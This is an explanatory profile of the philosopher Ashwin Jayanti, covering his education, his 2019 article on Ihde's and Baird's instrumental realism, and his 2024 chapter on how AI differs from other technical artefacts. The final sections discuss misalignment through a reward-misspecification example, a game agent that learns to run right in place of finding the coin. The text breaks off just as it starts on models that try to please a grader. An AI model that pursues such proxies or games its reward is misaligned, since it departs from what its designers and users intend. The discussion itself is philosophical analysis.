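# Ashwin Jayanti: career and work in the philosophy of technology

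## From mechanical engineering to a philosophy post at IIIT Hyderabad

Ashwin Jayanti is a philosopher of technology and an assistant professor at the International Institute of Information Technology, Hyderabad (IIIT Hyderabad), a university in southern India that specialises in computing. He took his first degree in mechanical engineering before moving to philosophy. His research concerns technical artefacts, which are physical things people make and use for a practical purpose, such as hammers or phones. He asks what makes an artefact the kind of thing it is, and whether it makes sense to call it morally good or bad. His IIIT Hyderabad faculty page, *Ashwin Jayanti*, lists three selected publications: a 2019 journal article on scientific instruments, a 2024 book chapter on AI, and an introductory essay on contemporary philosophy of technology that he put online in February 2019.

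The terms "ontology" and "normativity of artefacts" recur in descriptions of this work. Ontology is the study of what kinds of things exist and what makes something the kind of thing it is. An ontologist of artefacts might ask whether a television that has never worked is still a television, and whether the answer depends on what its makers intended. The normativity of artefacts concerns the standards that apply to them. Some of these are plainly practical. For example, a television with no sound is a bad television, but not a morally bad one. It is much harder to say whether any of the standards are moral.

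In *Prof. Ashwin Jayanti*, a profile that the freelance writer Deepa Shailendra wrote for IIIT Hyderabad's blog, Jayanti asks whether, if television makes people stupid, the fault lies in the device, in its effects or with its designer, and leaves the question open. Blaming the device implies that a television is at fault even in an empty room. Blaming the effects requires looking at what people watch and for how long, and may clear a television that shows chemistry lessons in a school. Most people are comfortable blaming a person rather than an object, but the engineers who designed the television did not choose the programmes.

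The question belongs to the philosophy of technology. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*, that name covers a wide variety of philosophical work that reflects on technology, and philosophers, engineers and scholars of science and technology still argue about what the field is and ought to be. IIIT Hyderabad's *Philosophy of Technology*, a short statement from the Human Sciences Research Centre, where Jayanti works, lists him and one colleague as the faculty involved. It starts from the observation that people now do hardly anything without involving some technology, and seldom examine their assumptions about it, such as the assumption that technologies are mere means to ends. The centre's philosophers ask whether the means also shape the ends, as when someone buys a step counter to get fitter and ends up wanting ten thousand steps. They also ask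 whether an artefact can be unethical in itself, whether technologies carry values, and how science and technology are related.

They move from the recent worry about bias in AI systems to the moral status of those systems. But bias alone does not raise the question of moral status, since a badly written exam can treat candidates unfairly without anyone wondering about the exam's moral status. Raising that question requires some further reason to think that an AI system differs from an exam.

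### Education

Jayanti went to school in Hyderabad and liked tinkering with things. He told Shailendra that engineering seemed the natural choice, and he took his bachelor's degree at a college affiliated to Anna University in Chennai. The course disappointed him because he found it "mostly theoretical". He then worked for an editing firm in Mumbai, among colleagues from other disciplines. There he discovered how little he knew of the world, and that he could freelance instead of keeping office hours.

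He came to philosophy through the literature of Dostoevsky, Camus and Sartre, writers associated with existentialism, the current of thought about how to live when nothing outside a person determines life's meaning. He wanted to understand the metaphysical themes in their work. Madras Christian College in Chennai was the nearest place to study philosophy and required no earlier training in it, so he took his master's there, supporting himself with freelance work.

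On a professor's advice, he went next to Jawaharlal Nehru University (JNU) in New Delhi, where he spent six years and took his doctorate at the Centre for Philosophy. He completed his thesis, *Phenomenological Hermeneutics of Technological Praxis* (2018), under Manidipa Sen. If the six years ended with the thesis, he arrived in about 2012. No CV or list of talks by Jayanti appears to be public, and the earlier steps are undated.

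In the title of the thesis, phenomenology means the study of experience as a person lives it. Hermeneutics is the theory of interpretation, which began with texts and later widened to human understanding in general. Praxis is practice. In *Towards a Hermeneutic Phenomenology of Technology*, Romele (2024) argues for joining phenomenology and hermeneutics because language, symbols and society have always shaped people's dealings with the world in advance, so a description of pure experience leaves something out. Romele adds that hermeneutics also depends on phenomenology, since anyone who interprets already assumes that there is meaning to find.

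In the television example, a phenomenologist would describe what it is like to follow a football match on a screen. A hermeneutic phenomenologist would add that the viewer once had to learn to read the replays, the cuts and the score in the corner, and no longer notices doing it. Romele wrote six years after Jayanti finished, so this explains the genre of the thesis but not Jayanti's own argument. The thesis has four chapters and 214 pages, but its entry in Shodhganga, the Indian archive of doctoral theses, has no abstract.

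Phenomenology and hermeneutics belong to continental philosophy, a family of traditions that developed mainly in Germany and France and tends to start from lived experience, history and interpretation. Analytic philosophy, which dominates in English-speaking universities, works by defining concepts closely and testing arguments step by step. People trained in one often read little of the other. Jayanti wants to use both to ask what technical artefacts are, how people define and refer to them, and why people ascribe moral significance to them, according to his IIIT Hyderabad page.

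It is possible to see how the combination might work, at least in outline. An analytic philosopher could ask whether the word "television" covers a phone that streams broadcasts. A phenomenologist could ask what changed at home when a family stopped sharing one screen. If part of being a television is to gather people in front of it, then the phone falls outside the word, and for a reason that no list of components would reveal. (The example is only an illustration; Jayanti may well prefer others.)

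His training had elements of both the analytic and continental traditions. Sen, who supervised his thesis, works on self-knowledge and on the intersection of the philosophy of language and the philosophy of mind, according to the World Humanities Report's *Manidipa Sen*. These subjects all have a large analytic literature. The thesis has a continental title, but its subtitle, *A Conceptual Investigation*, would also suit a work of analytic philosophy.

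### The post at IIIT Hyderabad

Jayanti taught at Gargi College and Kamala Nehru College, both part of Delhi University, as a guest lecturer and as an ad-hoc (temporary) assistant professor. While working in Delhi, he heard about IIIT Hyderabad and its attempts to bring computer science and the humanities together.

Jayanti writes that he joined in 2019, while Shailendra puts his arrival in the early days of the pandemic, which would mean 2020. Jayanti's date deserves more trust, since it is first-hand and names a year. Don Dcruz, another engineer who turned to philosophy, started at the same centre in December 2019, according to the employment history in IIT Delhi's *Don Dcruz*, so the centre was hiring philosophers at about that time. Jayanti may also have started late that year, which would put the two accounts only months apart.

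The centre's name also varies. Its own website uses Human Sciences Research Centre, while the institute's staff directory page, IIIT Hyderabad's *Ashwin Jayanti*, still uses Human Sciences Research Group. Both list Jayanti as an assistant professor.

He came to teach philosophy in a new five-year programme that awards both a bachelor's in computer science and a research master's in computing and human sciences. IIIT Hyderabad has admitted nobody to its earlier dual degree, in computer science and "exact humanities", since 2016. In *Undergraduate Admissions*, the institute justifies the newer programme by comparing computers with the printing press and with coal and oil. It argues that neither a science department nor a humanities department can understand changes on that scale alone, because each studies one side of them.

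The curriculum fits the argument fairly well. Students earn 201 credits and take about fifteen courses in the human sciences and the same number in computer science, along with some mathematics, natural science and linguistics. Compulsory courses fill most of the first two years, and electives begin in the third. In computer science, students learn to program, process natural language and build machine-learning systems. In the human sciences, they get an overview of sociology, history, literature, philosophy and cognitive science, then study one of them in more depth. The fifth-year thesis counts for as much as six courses.

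Telangana Today's *IIIT Hyderabad opens admissions into dual degree BTech programmes* (2023) reported that in May 2023 the institute opened direct admission to the programme for liberal arts students, hoping to draw more people from the humanities into computer science. As of March 2026, the general eligibility rule requires mathematics, physics and chemistry in the last year of school, so many of Jayanti's students are likely to resemble the engineering student he once was.

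He lists four courses, of which only Introduction to Philosophy of Technology is in his own field. It covers the main perspectives on technology, the relationship between science and technology, the normativity of artefacts and the philosophy of AI. Thinking and Knowing in the Human Sciences covers logic, critical thinking and the mind-body problem. Classical Text Readings covers political theory, theories of the state and political economy. Basics of Ethics combines normative ethics, the search for general principles of right and wrong, with practice on particular moral problems.

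His engineering background also shows in his interests in the philosophy of science. He told Shailendra that these are the nature of engineering and the kind of knowledge that goes into skills and crafts. A machinist may hear that a lathe is running badly but be unable to write down a rule for hearing it. A philosopher who takes scientific theories as the model of all knowledge will have trouble fitting the machinist's knowledge into that model.

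### Students and colleagues

Jayanti names five research students on his page: Harshdeep Singh, Murali Mukunda Bhat, Karthik Prasanna, Adala Vithesh Reddy and Arghya Roy. The institute has published summaries of two of their theses, and both are about AI.

Reddy's subject is moral decision-making by machines. IIIT Hyderabad's summary, *Adala Vithesh Reddy*, dates from October 2025. Its supervisor line is garbled and runs together the names of Radhika Krishnan and Jayanti, so the two probably supervised the work jointly. Reddy begins with Delphi, a 2021 system that Liwei Jiang and colleagues trained to judge situations described by users, based on the moral opinions of a large and varied crowd. The method borrows from the political philosopher John Rawls, who hoped to derive moral principles from the judgements of competent people. Reddy objects that Delphi fails Rawls's criteria for a competent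 moral judge.

In a more ambitious version of Delphi, designers would add principles from the top and adjust principles and opinions against each other until they fit. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium. Reddy argues that reaching it takes phronesis, Aristotle's term for practical wisdom, and that nobody can build phronesis into an AI system. This argument matters much more than the complaint about competence, because it is supposed to hold for AI systems in general, while the complaint concerns one model from 2021 and might not apply to a better one. Reddy relies on an account by the philosopher Paul Irikefe in which reflective equilibrium depends on the character of the person reflecting. A reader who thinks that wisdom shows in the quality of the judgements, whoever or whatever makes them, will not accept this premise.

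The thesis also discusses COMPAS, software that predicts from a questionnaire whether a defendant will offend again. Legal institutions use such scores in decisions about parole, policing and sentencing. Reddy considers how punishment could be a practice in Alasdair MacIntyre's sense, a shared activity with its own standards of excellence and its own rewards, and argues that a tool like COMPAS cannot carry on such a practice.

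Jayanti supervised Prasanna, who studied whether large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, reason by following rules. IIIT Hyderabad's *Karthik Prasanna N* focuses on the content effect, which is people's tendency to make more logical mistakes when premises clash with their beliefs. For example, "all mammals can fly" and "whales are mammals" validly imply that whales can fly, but people are more likely to misjudge such an argument than one with believable premises. Researchers have found the same weakness in language models, and some take it as a sign that the models reason as humans do. Others doubt that the models genuinely reason and attribute the results to quirks of the training data. Prasanna also pursued the question in a paper, *Does Content Effect in LLMs Point to Genuine Reasoning?*, under a fuller form of the name that includes "Natarajan".

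The evidence is a problem for both camps. Anything that strictly followed a rule of logic would not be affected by whether whales fly, so the content effect counts against rule-following. But humans show the effect too, and few people conclude that humans never reason.

The AI topics Jayanti offers to supervise are the ethics of AI, bias and fairness, creativity, whether "intelligence" is the right word for what AI systems have, rule-following, and the alignment problem, which is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. The topic of rule-following goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein, who asked what makes it true that someone is following a rule rather than behaving in a way that happens to fit it. Jayanti also offers to supervise work on the ontology and moral status of technical artefacts and on the history and philosophy of science and technology. The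 list suggests what he would like students to work on, but it doesn't show what positions he holds.

The centre lists only one other person under philosophy of technology, Saurabh Todariya. Like Jayanti, Todariya studied at JNU's Centre for Philosophy, where he wrote a doctoral thesis on time and consciousness in the manner of the German phenomenologist Martin Heidegger. According to IIIT Hyderabad's *Saurabh Todariya*, he then held a postdoctoral post at the National Institute of Advanced Studies in Bengaluru, which ran the website where Jayanti published his introductory essay.

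Todariya, Sangeetha Menon of that institute and Tilak Agerwala edited *AI, Consciousness and The New Humanism* (2024), a collection with contributors from computer science, neuroscience, psychiatry, philosophy and other fields. Jayanti contributed the chapter *Investigating the Ontology of AI vis-à-vis Technical Artefacts*, which compares AI systems with ordinary artefacts. Todariya's chapter, on Heidegger, AI and affordances, approaches AI through the body and its surroundings. Affordances are the possibilities for action that surroundings offer, as a chair offers a seat.

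## Scientific instruments as a source of knowledge: his 2019 article

In 2019, five years before the chapter on AI, Jayanti published *Instrumental Realisms and Their Ontological Commitments* in the journal *Techné: Research in Philosophy and Technology*. The article starts from instrumental realism, the view that scientific instruments and their use connect science to reality more than theories do. Jayanti asks what instruments and knowledge must be if this view is right. A view's "ontological commitments" are the things that must exist for it to be true.

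Instrumental realism is easy to confuse with instrumentalism, which treats theories as mere tools for prediction. It also differs from scientific realism, the view that successful theories are at least roughly true and that the things they describe, such as electrons, exist. A standard objection to scientific realism is that several theories can predict the same observations, so a theory's success doesn't show that the things it describes exist. In *Five Theses on Instrumental Realism*, Baird (1988) imagines that computer diskettes store information radioactively, but that IBM, worried about sales, tells everyone they are magnetic. The public's theory is false, yet it predicts everything the public sees. Still, nobody who uses the diskettes doubts that something on them stores the information, and that confidence comes from using them.

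The article compares two versions of instrumental realism, one by the American philosopher Don Ihde and the other by his compatriot Davis Baird. Jayanti notes in the abstract on PhilPeople that they developed these versions independently. Against the background of scientific realism, he sets out to identify what each version assumes about what exists and what can count as knowledge, and to assess what each contributes to understanding science, technology and the relation between them. The abstract does not include his assessment. The pairing suits his wish to join two philosophical traditions, since Ihde came out of phenomenology and Baird out of the philosophy of science of Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos.

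IIIT Hyderabad lists postphenomenology, Ihde's approach, among Jayanti's specialisations. His introductory essay *A Bird's Eye View of Contemporary Philosophy of Technology* appeared the same year on the website Barefoot Philosophers.

### Ihde on perceiving with instruments

Postphenomenology studies how particular technologies shape people's experience of the world. According to *The Activist Potential of Postmodern Phenomenology of Technology*, it combines phenomenology with American pragmatism's rejection of fixed essences and foundations. In *Instrumental Realism*, Ihde (1991) argued for a "praxis-perception" approach to science, which starts from what scientists do and perceive.

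Much of Ihde's position developed from his disagreement with Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology. Husserl blamed Galileo for replacing the world people perceive with a mathematical one. As Valenti (2024) recounts in *«Imagi(ni)ng Technologies» On Don Ihde’s Postphenomenological Account of Technoscience*, Ihde answered that Galileo never left the perceived world, since he saw the moon's mountains and craters through a telescope. Ihde also denied that there had ever been a pure perception for technology to spoil, since even geometry grew out of practices of measuring. But every instrument hides some things while showing others, as when a telescope enlarges a crater and cuts off the surrounding sky.

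Ihde distinguished two ways of perceiving with a tool. In an embodied relation, such as wearing glasses or feeling the pavement through a cane, the tool becomes almost part of the body. In a hermeneutic relation, people have to interpret what the instrument displays. Radio astronomers, for example, work from images of things the eye cannot see. Valenti puts Galileo's telescope in the hermeneutic group, which is debatable, because the moon still looks like the moon through a telescope.

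The realism applies to cases like greenhouse gases. Ihde held that scientists perceive these gases "instrumentally" and do not merely infer them. Satellites alone are not enough for this, because a map of the whole planet's temperature at one moment would be a "blip" in the history of the ice ages. Many scientists also have to read the traces that earlier climates left in the Earth. A critic could reasonably reply that comparing such records is what most people mean by inference. Ihde's answer depends on treating interpretation as part of perception, as it is when someone reads a word without first noticing the letters.

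### Baird on knowledge in things

Baird's five theses of 1988 are mainly about what is real:

1. Whether something exists is a separate question from what it is like. Baird's example is the dispute over whether Terry Winograd's language program of the early 1970s understood English. Both sides agreed that something was happening on the chips, and they disagreed about whether it resembled human understanding.
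2. If people can use something to produce reliable effects, they are in touch with a piece of the real world. Baird takes this argument from the philosopher Ian Hacking. Physicists who routinely work with electrons treat them much as gardeners treat rose bushes.
3. If an old term described something real, historians should be able to trace it to a modern one. James Watt made water by sparking one part of "pure air" with two parts of "phlogiston", and modern chemists would say oxygen and hydrogen.
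4. Instruments often fail to work as expected, so a working one is more than a social convention. M. S. Livingston improved an early cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles, by adding metal shims to its magnet. He thought he was making the magnetic field even. In fact the shims weakened it towards the edge, which focused the beam.
5. People build instruments by tinkering. They know, for instance, that a steel shaft in a vacuum lasts longer in a brass bearing than in a steel one, but they have no general theory of instrument-making.

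The last thesis makes Baird more cautious than a scientific realist. If tinkerers can reach only the phenomena that suit their tricks, science has a convenience sample of nature, and Baird advises against taking theories too literally when they generalise far beyond it. The third thesis is the most generous. The match between phlogiston and hydrogen holds only for a late version of the theory, because earlier chemists had used "phlogiston" for a substance that people breathe out, which Baird agrees does not exist.

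Baird's 2004 book *Thing Knowledge* begins with the electric motor that Michael Faraday built in 1821, in which a wire hanging in a bath of mercury circles a magnet when current flows. Faraday sent ready-made copies to other scientists. They agreed that the wire moved but disagreed about why, and within six months Peter Barlow had built a variant with a star-shaped wheel. Baird concludes that the motor itself carried knowledge, including some of Faraday's manual skill, which a written description would have missed. He calls this "thing knowledge" and says philosophers have neglected it because they work with words.

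Knowledge is usually defined as justified true belief, but a motor has no beliefs. In *Thing Knowledge*, an article that preceded the book, Baird (2002) drops belief and substitutes function for truth. Mechanics call a wheel "true" when it spins without wobbling. Baird identifies five ideals that truth serves in science. People can use a scientific truth without knowing how anyone discovered it, can rely on it, and can keep relying on it over time. It connects them with the world, and whether it holds depends more on the world than on their wishes. He argues that the same ideals apply to working devices.

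"Function" normally suggests a purpose, which would bring in the designer's intentions. Baird prefers something closer to a mathematical function, a set of ordered pairs that gives one output for each input. His example is the photomultiplier, a tube that turns light into electric current and amplifies it more than two million times. The early tubes gave different currents for equally bright light, depending on where it struck, so the current was not a function of brightness alone. One designer, who did not know why the tubes were uneven, put a quartz plate in front of the tube to spread the light. This averaged out the differences, so that each brightness gave nearly the same current every time.

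### One spectrometer, two accounts

That designer was building a direct-reading spectrometer, which measures how much of each element a metal sample contains. Each element gives off light at its own wavelengths, and the brightness of that light indicates the amount. In the older instrument, the light left lines on photographic film and an analyst worked out the amounts from them. In the new one, photomultipliers replaced the film and electronic circuits replaced the analyst.

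Baird sees these as substitutions of one function for another, with the circuits now holding part of what the analyst knew. The metalworkers who used the instrument may not have known how it detected light, but they relied on its results to make their metal.

An account in Ihde's terms would begin with the person reading the result. Reading lines on film and reading a figure for manganese are different skills, and a practised worker takes the figure as a plain fact about the metal. The new instrument could analyse only elements selected beforehand, so it would miss an unexpected contaminant that might have left a line on the film. Baird mentions this limit as a trade-off, along with greater cost and bulk. For a postphenomenologist, it also changes what the worker can perceive.

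The two accounts are compatible up to this point, but they differ over the spectrometer once the metalworks closes for the night. On Baird's view the idle instrument still bears knowledge, whereas on Ihde's there is no knowing until someone returns to interpret a result.

Ihde's and Baird's writings suggest the following contrast with scientific realism:

| View | What exists | What counts as knowledge |
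|---|---|---|
| Scientific realism | The things that successful theories describe, more or less as described | Theories that are true or nearly true |
| Ihde | A world that people encounter through their bodies and technologies | What people perceive with instruments and learn to interpret |
| Baird | Whatever instruments can reliably act on, even if people misunderstand it | Theories, and also artefacts that work |

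Ihde's entry in the middle column is harder to pin down. Langsdorf (2016), in *From Interrelational Ontology to Instrumental Ethics*, links Ihde's instrumental realism to an ontology of relations, which rejects the split between mind and matter that Langsdorf still finds in Husserl. Baird's ontology has an extra component, which draws on Popper's division of reality into three worlds: things, mental events, and objective knowledge, which includes theories. Baird moves instruments from the world of things to the world of objective knowledge.

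### Knowledge without a knower

Pitt (2005), reviewing Baird's book, found the historical chapters convincing but complained that this move solves the problem "by fiat", since it takes a person to recognise a measurement as a measurement. Pitt adds that the same is true of theories, and that people turn both theories and instruments into knowledge by what they do with them. This concedes much of Baird's main claim, that things bear knowledge on a par with words, because the objection applies equally to both. The remaining dispute is whether even an unread book contains knowledge.

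Baird had already answered this in the 2002 article. Popper held that a book belongs to objective knowledge if somebody could in principle understand it, whether or not anyone does. Baird extends the test to artefacts and admits that too many things then pass. A spider's web catches insects reliably, so perhaps it bears knowledge of insect-catching, and perhaps the solar system bears knowledge of gravity. He would rather accept these odd results than rely on intentions, but as a compromise he suggests requiring that a human made the object, whether or not they understood it.

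The compromise looks weak. One of Baird's five ideals requires a connection with people, but a farmer who leaves a spider's web in place to catch flies seems to provide that connection without making anything. Relying on the maker's understanding would be no easier, since Livingston's shims worked even though he was wrong about what they did.

A postphenomenologist could also deny that an instrument has a single function. Photomultipliers produce a small current even in the dark, which their makers regarded as noise but other engineers used to jam radar. Baird treats this example as a reason to avoid appealing to intentions, but it seems at least as good a reason to ask who is using the photomultiplier.

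Ruyant's *Extracting Ontological Commitments from Experimental Practice* (2025) identifies a problem for the inference from using something to its being real. The inference is supposed to extend from ordinary objects to electrons, but on most philosophical accounts ordinary artefacts depend on minds or language, and so are not real in the sense that realists want. Baird could reply that a rose bush is not an artefact, and that there is something to hammer with even if it is a hammer only because people make it one. That "something" may be too vague to satisfy many realists. If Ruyant is right, the dispute about instruments depends partly on what artefacts are, which is Jayanti's main subject.

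Ihde has nearly the opposite problem. Valenti objects that, despite Ihde's realism, whatever an instrument shows must still make sense to a human interpreter, so instruments never become independent of people. Ihde has a fair reply about existence, since someone who needs glasses to see a bus does not conclude that the bus depends on the glasses. But it does not help with instruments that run with little human involvement, which Valenti thinks Ihde never seriously considered. Valenti's example is Destination Earth, a digital model of the planet that the European Commission sponsors to predict the effects of climate change. Baird's account fits this case better because it does not require an observer.

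Valenti also finds Ihde unclear on whether scientific progress ultimately depends on technology or on communities of scientists. Dusek (2008), in *Ihde’s Instrumental Realism and the Marxist Account of Technology in Experimental Science*, offers the historian Edgar Zilsel's social account, in which experimental science arose when illiterate craftspeople came into contact with scholars. This account would help explain why people began to extend their senses systematically, which the invention of the telescope does not explain by itself.

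Few published works seem to discuss Jayanti's article. Valenti cites it twice, once for the idea that technology shaped science from the start and once for the phrase "epistemic optimism", which Valenti applies to Ihde's faith in science. The phrase suggests that Jayanti also saw Ihde as hopeful about what instruments let people know, but it doesn't show whether Jayanti shared that hope. Valenti does not discuss the comparison with Baird.

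## How AI differs from other artefacts: his 2024 chapter

In *Investigating the Ontology of AI vis-à-vis Technical Artefacts*, Jayanti challenges a common defence of AI, that AI systems are no different from earlier, "unintelligent" technologies. If so, the economic, ethical and existential threats from AI are either of a familiar kind or exaggerated. Jayanti thinks this defence benefits from a gap in the debate. Philosophers have mostly asked whether AI systems are really intelligent, and what follows morally if they are autonomous agents that nobody controls. He asks instead how an AI system differs from an ordinary artefact, using theories of what artefacts are for.

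Philosophers have had a similar argument about nanotechnology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*, some see no need for a separate ethics of nanotechnology, because its dangers, such as toxic substances in consumer goods, are variations on older ones or intensified forms of them. But the defence of AI is incomplete even if its premise is true, because a familiar kind of danger can still be much bigger than before. And since a new kind of failure can be harmless, proving that AI differs in kind from a hammer would remove one reason for complacency without showing that AI is dangerous.

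### What gives an artefact its function

An artefact's technical function is what the artefact is for, as distinct from everything else it does. A laptop fan cools the computer and makes noise, but only the cooling is its function. Philosophers disagree about what makes an effect a function.

On an intentionalist theory, an artefact's function depends on what designers or users intend. In Karen Neander's version, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact*, an object has a function if a designer selects it for an effect they hope it will have. Someone who pounds in a nail with the heel of a shoe gives the heel that function at once. John Searle's version relies on shared intentions, such as the collective acceptance that turns pieces of paper into money. Jayanti observes in a note that Searle extends this idea from social objects to technical ones.

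On a non-intentionalist theory, an artefact's function usually depends on a history of selection and reproduction. Beth Preston, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, holds that plates are for holding food because people kept making plates that held it well. A plate can also have a function within a larger system, such as catching water under a potted plant. Preston does not deny that potters have purposes, but argues that those purposes spread along with the plates. Nobody could intend to put a plate under a potted plant in a culture that lacked either one.

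Both kinds of theory have trouble with some cases. Artiga, in *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, points out that a totem pole can strengthen a group's identity without anyone in the group intending it. This looks like a function, but intentionalist theories can't explain it. History-based theories have trouble with Otto Gideon Sundback's first zipper, which was surely for joining two edges of cloth even though there were no earlier zippers to copy. Artiga responds by combining the theories, so that in the clearest cases an artefact has both the right history and someone who intends the effect. Eaton, in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, rejects the appeal to makers' intentions altogether and defends a selection account modelled on biology.

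Pieter Vermaas and Wybo Houkes proposed four requirements for judging such theories. Houkes and Vermaas (2010), in *Technical Functions*, word them roughly as follows:

1. **Proper and accidental functions.** A theory should separate an artefact's few lasting functions from its passing ones. Chairs are for sitting on, even if people sometimes stand on them to change a light bulb.
2. **Malfunction.** An artefact can have a function that it fails to perform. A broken kettle is still for boiling water.
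3. **Support.** There must be some grounds for ascribing the function. Nobody can make a chair into a flying machine by wishing.
4. **Innovation.** A new kind of artefact can have a function from the start, as the first telephone did.

Their own theory is mainly intentionalist. A designer works out a plan for using the artefact, has good reason to think the plan will succeed, and passes it on to users. They count many people as designers, including Alexander Graham Bell, who developed the telephone to help the hard of hearing, and a parent who uses a telephone to listen in on a sleeping child.

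In *Of marigold beer*, a reply to an early version, Preston (2003) argued that no theory meets all four requirements. Vermaas and Houkes had argued that reproduction theories fail on innovation, since a new artefact has no history. Preston answered that intentionalist theories, including theirs, fail to separate proper functions from accidental ones. Someone who stands on a chair, for example, also intends to use it that way. Preston suspected that the requirements were inconsistent and recommended dropping innovation to keep what is social about artefacts.

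Preston's view has a serious drawback. If an inventor's first zipper jams, on this view it has no function at all, so it is hard to say what the inventor is trying to fix. Jayanti mentions Preston's objection in a note but keeps all four requirements as a heuristic. This seems reasonable for comparing artefacts, since it does not require choosing a theory first.

### A plate and a spam filter

The theories give similar results for most household objects but different results for a trained AI system. Suppose, to use an example that is not from the chapter, that a company trains a spam filter on messages that users have marked as spam. Training adjusts the filter's internal numbers until its classifications match the users' marks.

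For an intentionalist, the plate and the filter are much alike. The potter intends the plate to hold food, so a plate that leaks is malfunctioning. The designers intend the filter to catch fraud and unwanted advertising, so a filter that throws away wanted newsletters is malfunctioning too.

The main difference is in what justifies the designer's confidence that the artefact will work. Houkes and Vermaas want that confidence to rest on knowledge of the object's physical capacities. Potters, for example, know that fired clay is hard and watertight, which gives them good reason to expect the plate to work. The filter's designers may know only that it did well on past messages. Jayanti does consider the physical side of AI in another note. He cites analog chips, which can run machine-learning algorithms faster and more efficiently than digital ones, as a sign that the structure of AI systems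 matters. But knowledge of the chip would not explain why the filter rejected a particular email.

Non-intentionalist theories explain an artefact's function by its history. People have copied the plate for centuries. The filter may have two histories, because companies copy filters that sell, and because training has already kept the settings that matched users' marks and changed the ones that did not. If training counts as selection, a new filter has a function on the day of its release, though Preston would deny that a new zipper has one. AI would then be an exception to the usual complaint that these theories cannot handle innovation.

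Training does not obviously count, because it typically adjusts one set of numbers many times, whereas natural selection works on a population of copies. Still, features of the filter persist because of what they did earlier, which is the part of natural selection that these theories require.

If so, the filter's function is to match users' marks, which is not quite the same as catching spam. Bored subscribers often mark a newsletter as spam because it is quicker than unsubscribing. A filter that learns to discard newsletters would then be doing what training selected it to do, but an intentionalist would call it faulty.

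### Misalignment and unintended consequences

Jayanti's boldest claim about the difference between AI and other artefacts is in the chapter's sixth note and concerns the alignment problem. He grants that ordinary artefacts have a similar problem and argues that it is nevertheless a different one:

1. Ordinary artefacts have unintended consequences, which resemble misalignment.
2. Unintended consequences involve a break between the designer's intentions and the context of use.
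3. Misalignment involves a break between the designer's intentions and the technical function itself.
4. Ordinary artefacts do not have a break of this latter kind.
5. In this sense, the alignment problem is unique to AI systems, although they can have unintended consequences as well.

Jayanti does not spell out the claim that ordinary artefacts lack such a break, but the conclusion depends on it.

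A mobile phone illustrates unintended consequences. Its designers meant it to carry speech and had in mind people who were not driving. If a motorist answers a call at speed and crashes, the phone has still worked as designed.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates misalignment with a well-known example from a video game. Researchers rewarded an AI agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, which earned the same reward as looking for the coin. If the coin is somewhere else, running right no longer leads the agent to it.

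The new level merely exposes a tendency that the agent acquired in training, whereas the motorist's phone had no such hidden tendency. The agent's problem therefore does not lie in the context, even though it appears only when somebody moves the coin.

### Is the problem unique to AI?

No published reply to this argument seems to exist. The objections below are therefore new ones, although some of them draw on published work.

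Software bugs are the obvious counterexample. A programmer who types a minus sign for a plus makes a calculator that subtracts when it should add, so the gap between intention and result exists before anyone uses it. Malfunctioning devices in general look similar. According to the *Philosophy of Technology* entry, many philosophers define malfunction as a mismatch between actual and intended behaviour, and a misaligned system fits that definition.

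Jayanti could answer that the calculator is still for adding and merely fails to add. Its function matches the designer's intention, and only its behaviour departs from both. With misalignment, on this view, the function itself has changed, and the evidence is that the system remains competent. The coin-collecting agent makes its way skilfully to the wrong place, whereas a broken machine might move at random.

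Competence does not settle the matter, though. Some automatic doors detect movement because their designers want them to open for people, and people usually move. Such a door may close on someone who stands still, even though every part works. Nobody would call it an AI system, although it responds very reliably to movement when its designers cared about people.

A better reply to this example is that the designers chose movement as a stand-in for people, so they could see that choice in the plans and add a second sensor. By contrast, "run right" became a stand-in for "find the coin" during training, without anyone choosing it, and the designers might not have found out until the coin moved.

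The environmental philosopher Steven Vogel would say that something like this is true of everything people build. On his view, as the *Artifact* entry describes it, every builder depends on processes that the builder did not design and does not fully understand, so there is always a gap between intention and consequences. Bakers, for example, do not design the yeast they use. This is a good objection to any claim that only AI escapes its makers, but it is less effective against the narrower claim that training can settle what a machine is competent at, because yeast does not determine the purpose of bread.

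A deeper problem is that Jayanti's description of misalignment as a gap between intention and function seems to depend on which theory of function is true. If designers' intentions determine the function, the function cannot depart from those intentions. An intentionalist of this kind would have to call the misaligned system defective or deny that it ever had the intended function. Houkes and Vermaas's support requirement allows the second answer, because if the designers had no good reason to think that the agent would look for coins, perhaps it was never a coin-collector.

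"Function" could instead mean whatever inputs and outputs the device has, which is close to Baird's use of the word. In that sense, the gap is easy to find, but every faulty calculator has it too.

A non-intentionalist theory suits Jayanti's description of misalignment better because it allows an artefact's function to differ from its designer's intention, but it allows this for ordinary artefacts too. Bell wanted to help the hard of hearing, but people kept making telephones because the devices let almost anyone talk at a distance. On a reproduction theory, the telephone's function is now quite different from the one Bell intended.

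The best defence of Jayanti's claim probably rests on when the departure happens and who brings it about. The telephone's function changed over years, as engineers and customers found new purposes for it. The spam filter can come out of training with a function that nobody intended at any stage. This is a real difference, and it does not require the filter to be intelligent or autonomous.

Even so, the distinction seems to be between artefacts that people build to a plan and artefacts that they obtain by selection, rather than between AI and everything else. Most current AI belongs to the second group, but Artiga also mentions roses, which people have bred for centuries, and electronic circuits that engineers have produced by imitating evolution. A breeder who selects guard dogs for how readily they bark may end up with dogs that bark at harmless things, such as the postman or the rain. Many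 older AI systems, by contrast, were built to a plan. An expert system in which programmers write every rule by hand has more in common with the calculator than with the spam filter.

That is a weaker conclusion than saying AI is unique, but it would still be enough to answer the claim that AI is just like earlier machines, because few earlier machines came about by selection. One of Jayanti's notes also fits the weaker conclusion better. It cites Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, as quoted in Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*. Wiener thought that people's poor grasp of their own purposes had done little harm in the past only because their technology was so limited. If so, part of the alignment problem is old, and the change is in how much machines can do.

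### Models that try to please the grader

The coin-collecting agent is not an ideal example for Jayanti under a selection theory of function. The researchers rewarded it for getting coins, so that is arguably still its function, and an agent that runs past a coin is malfunctioning. A clearer example would be a system whose training rewards something other than what its designers want.

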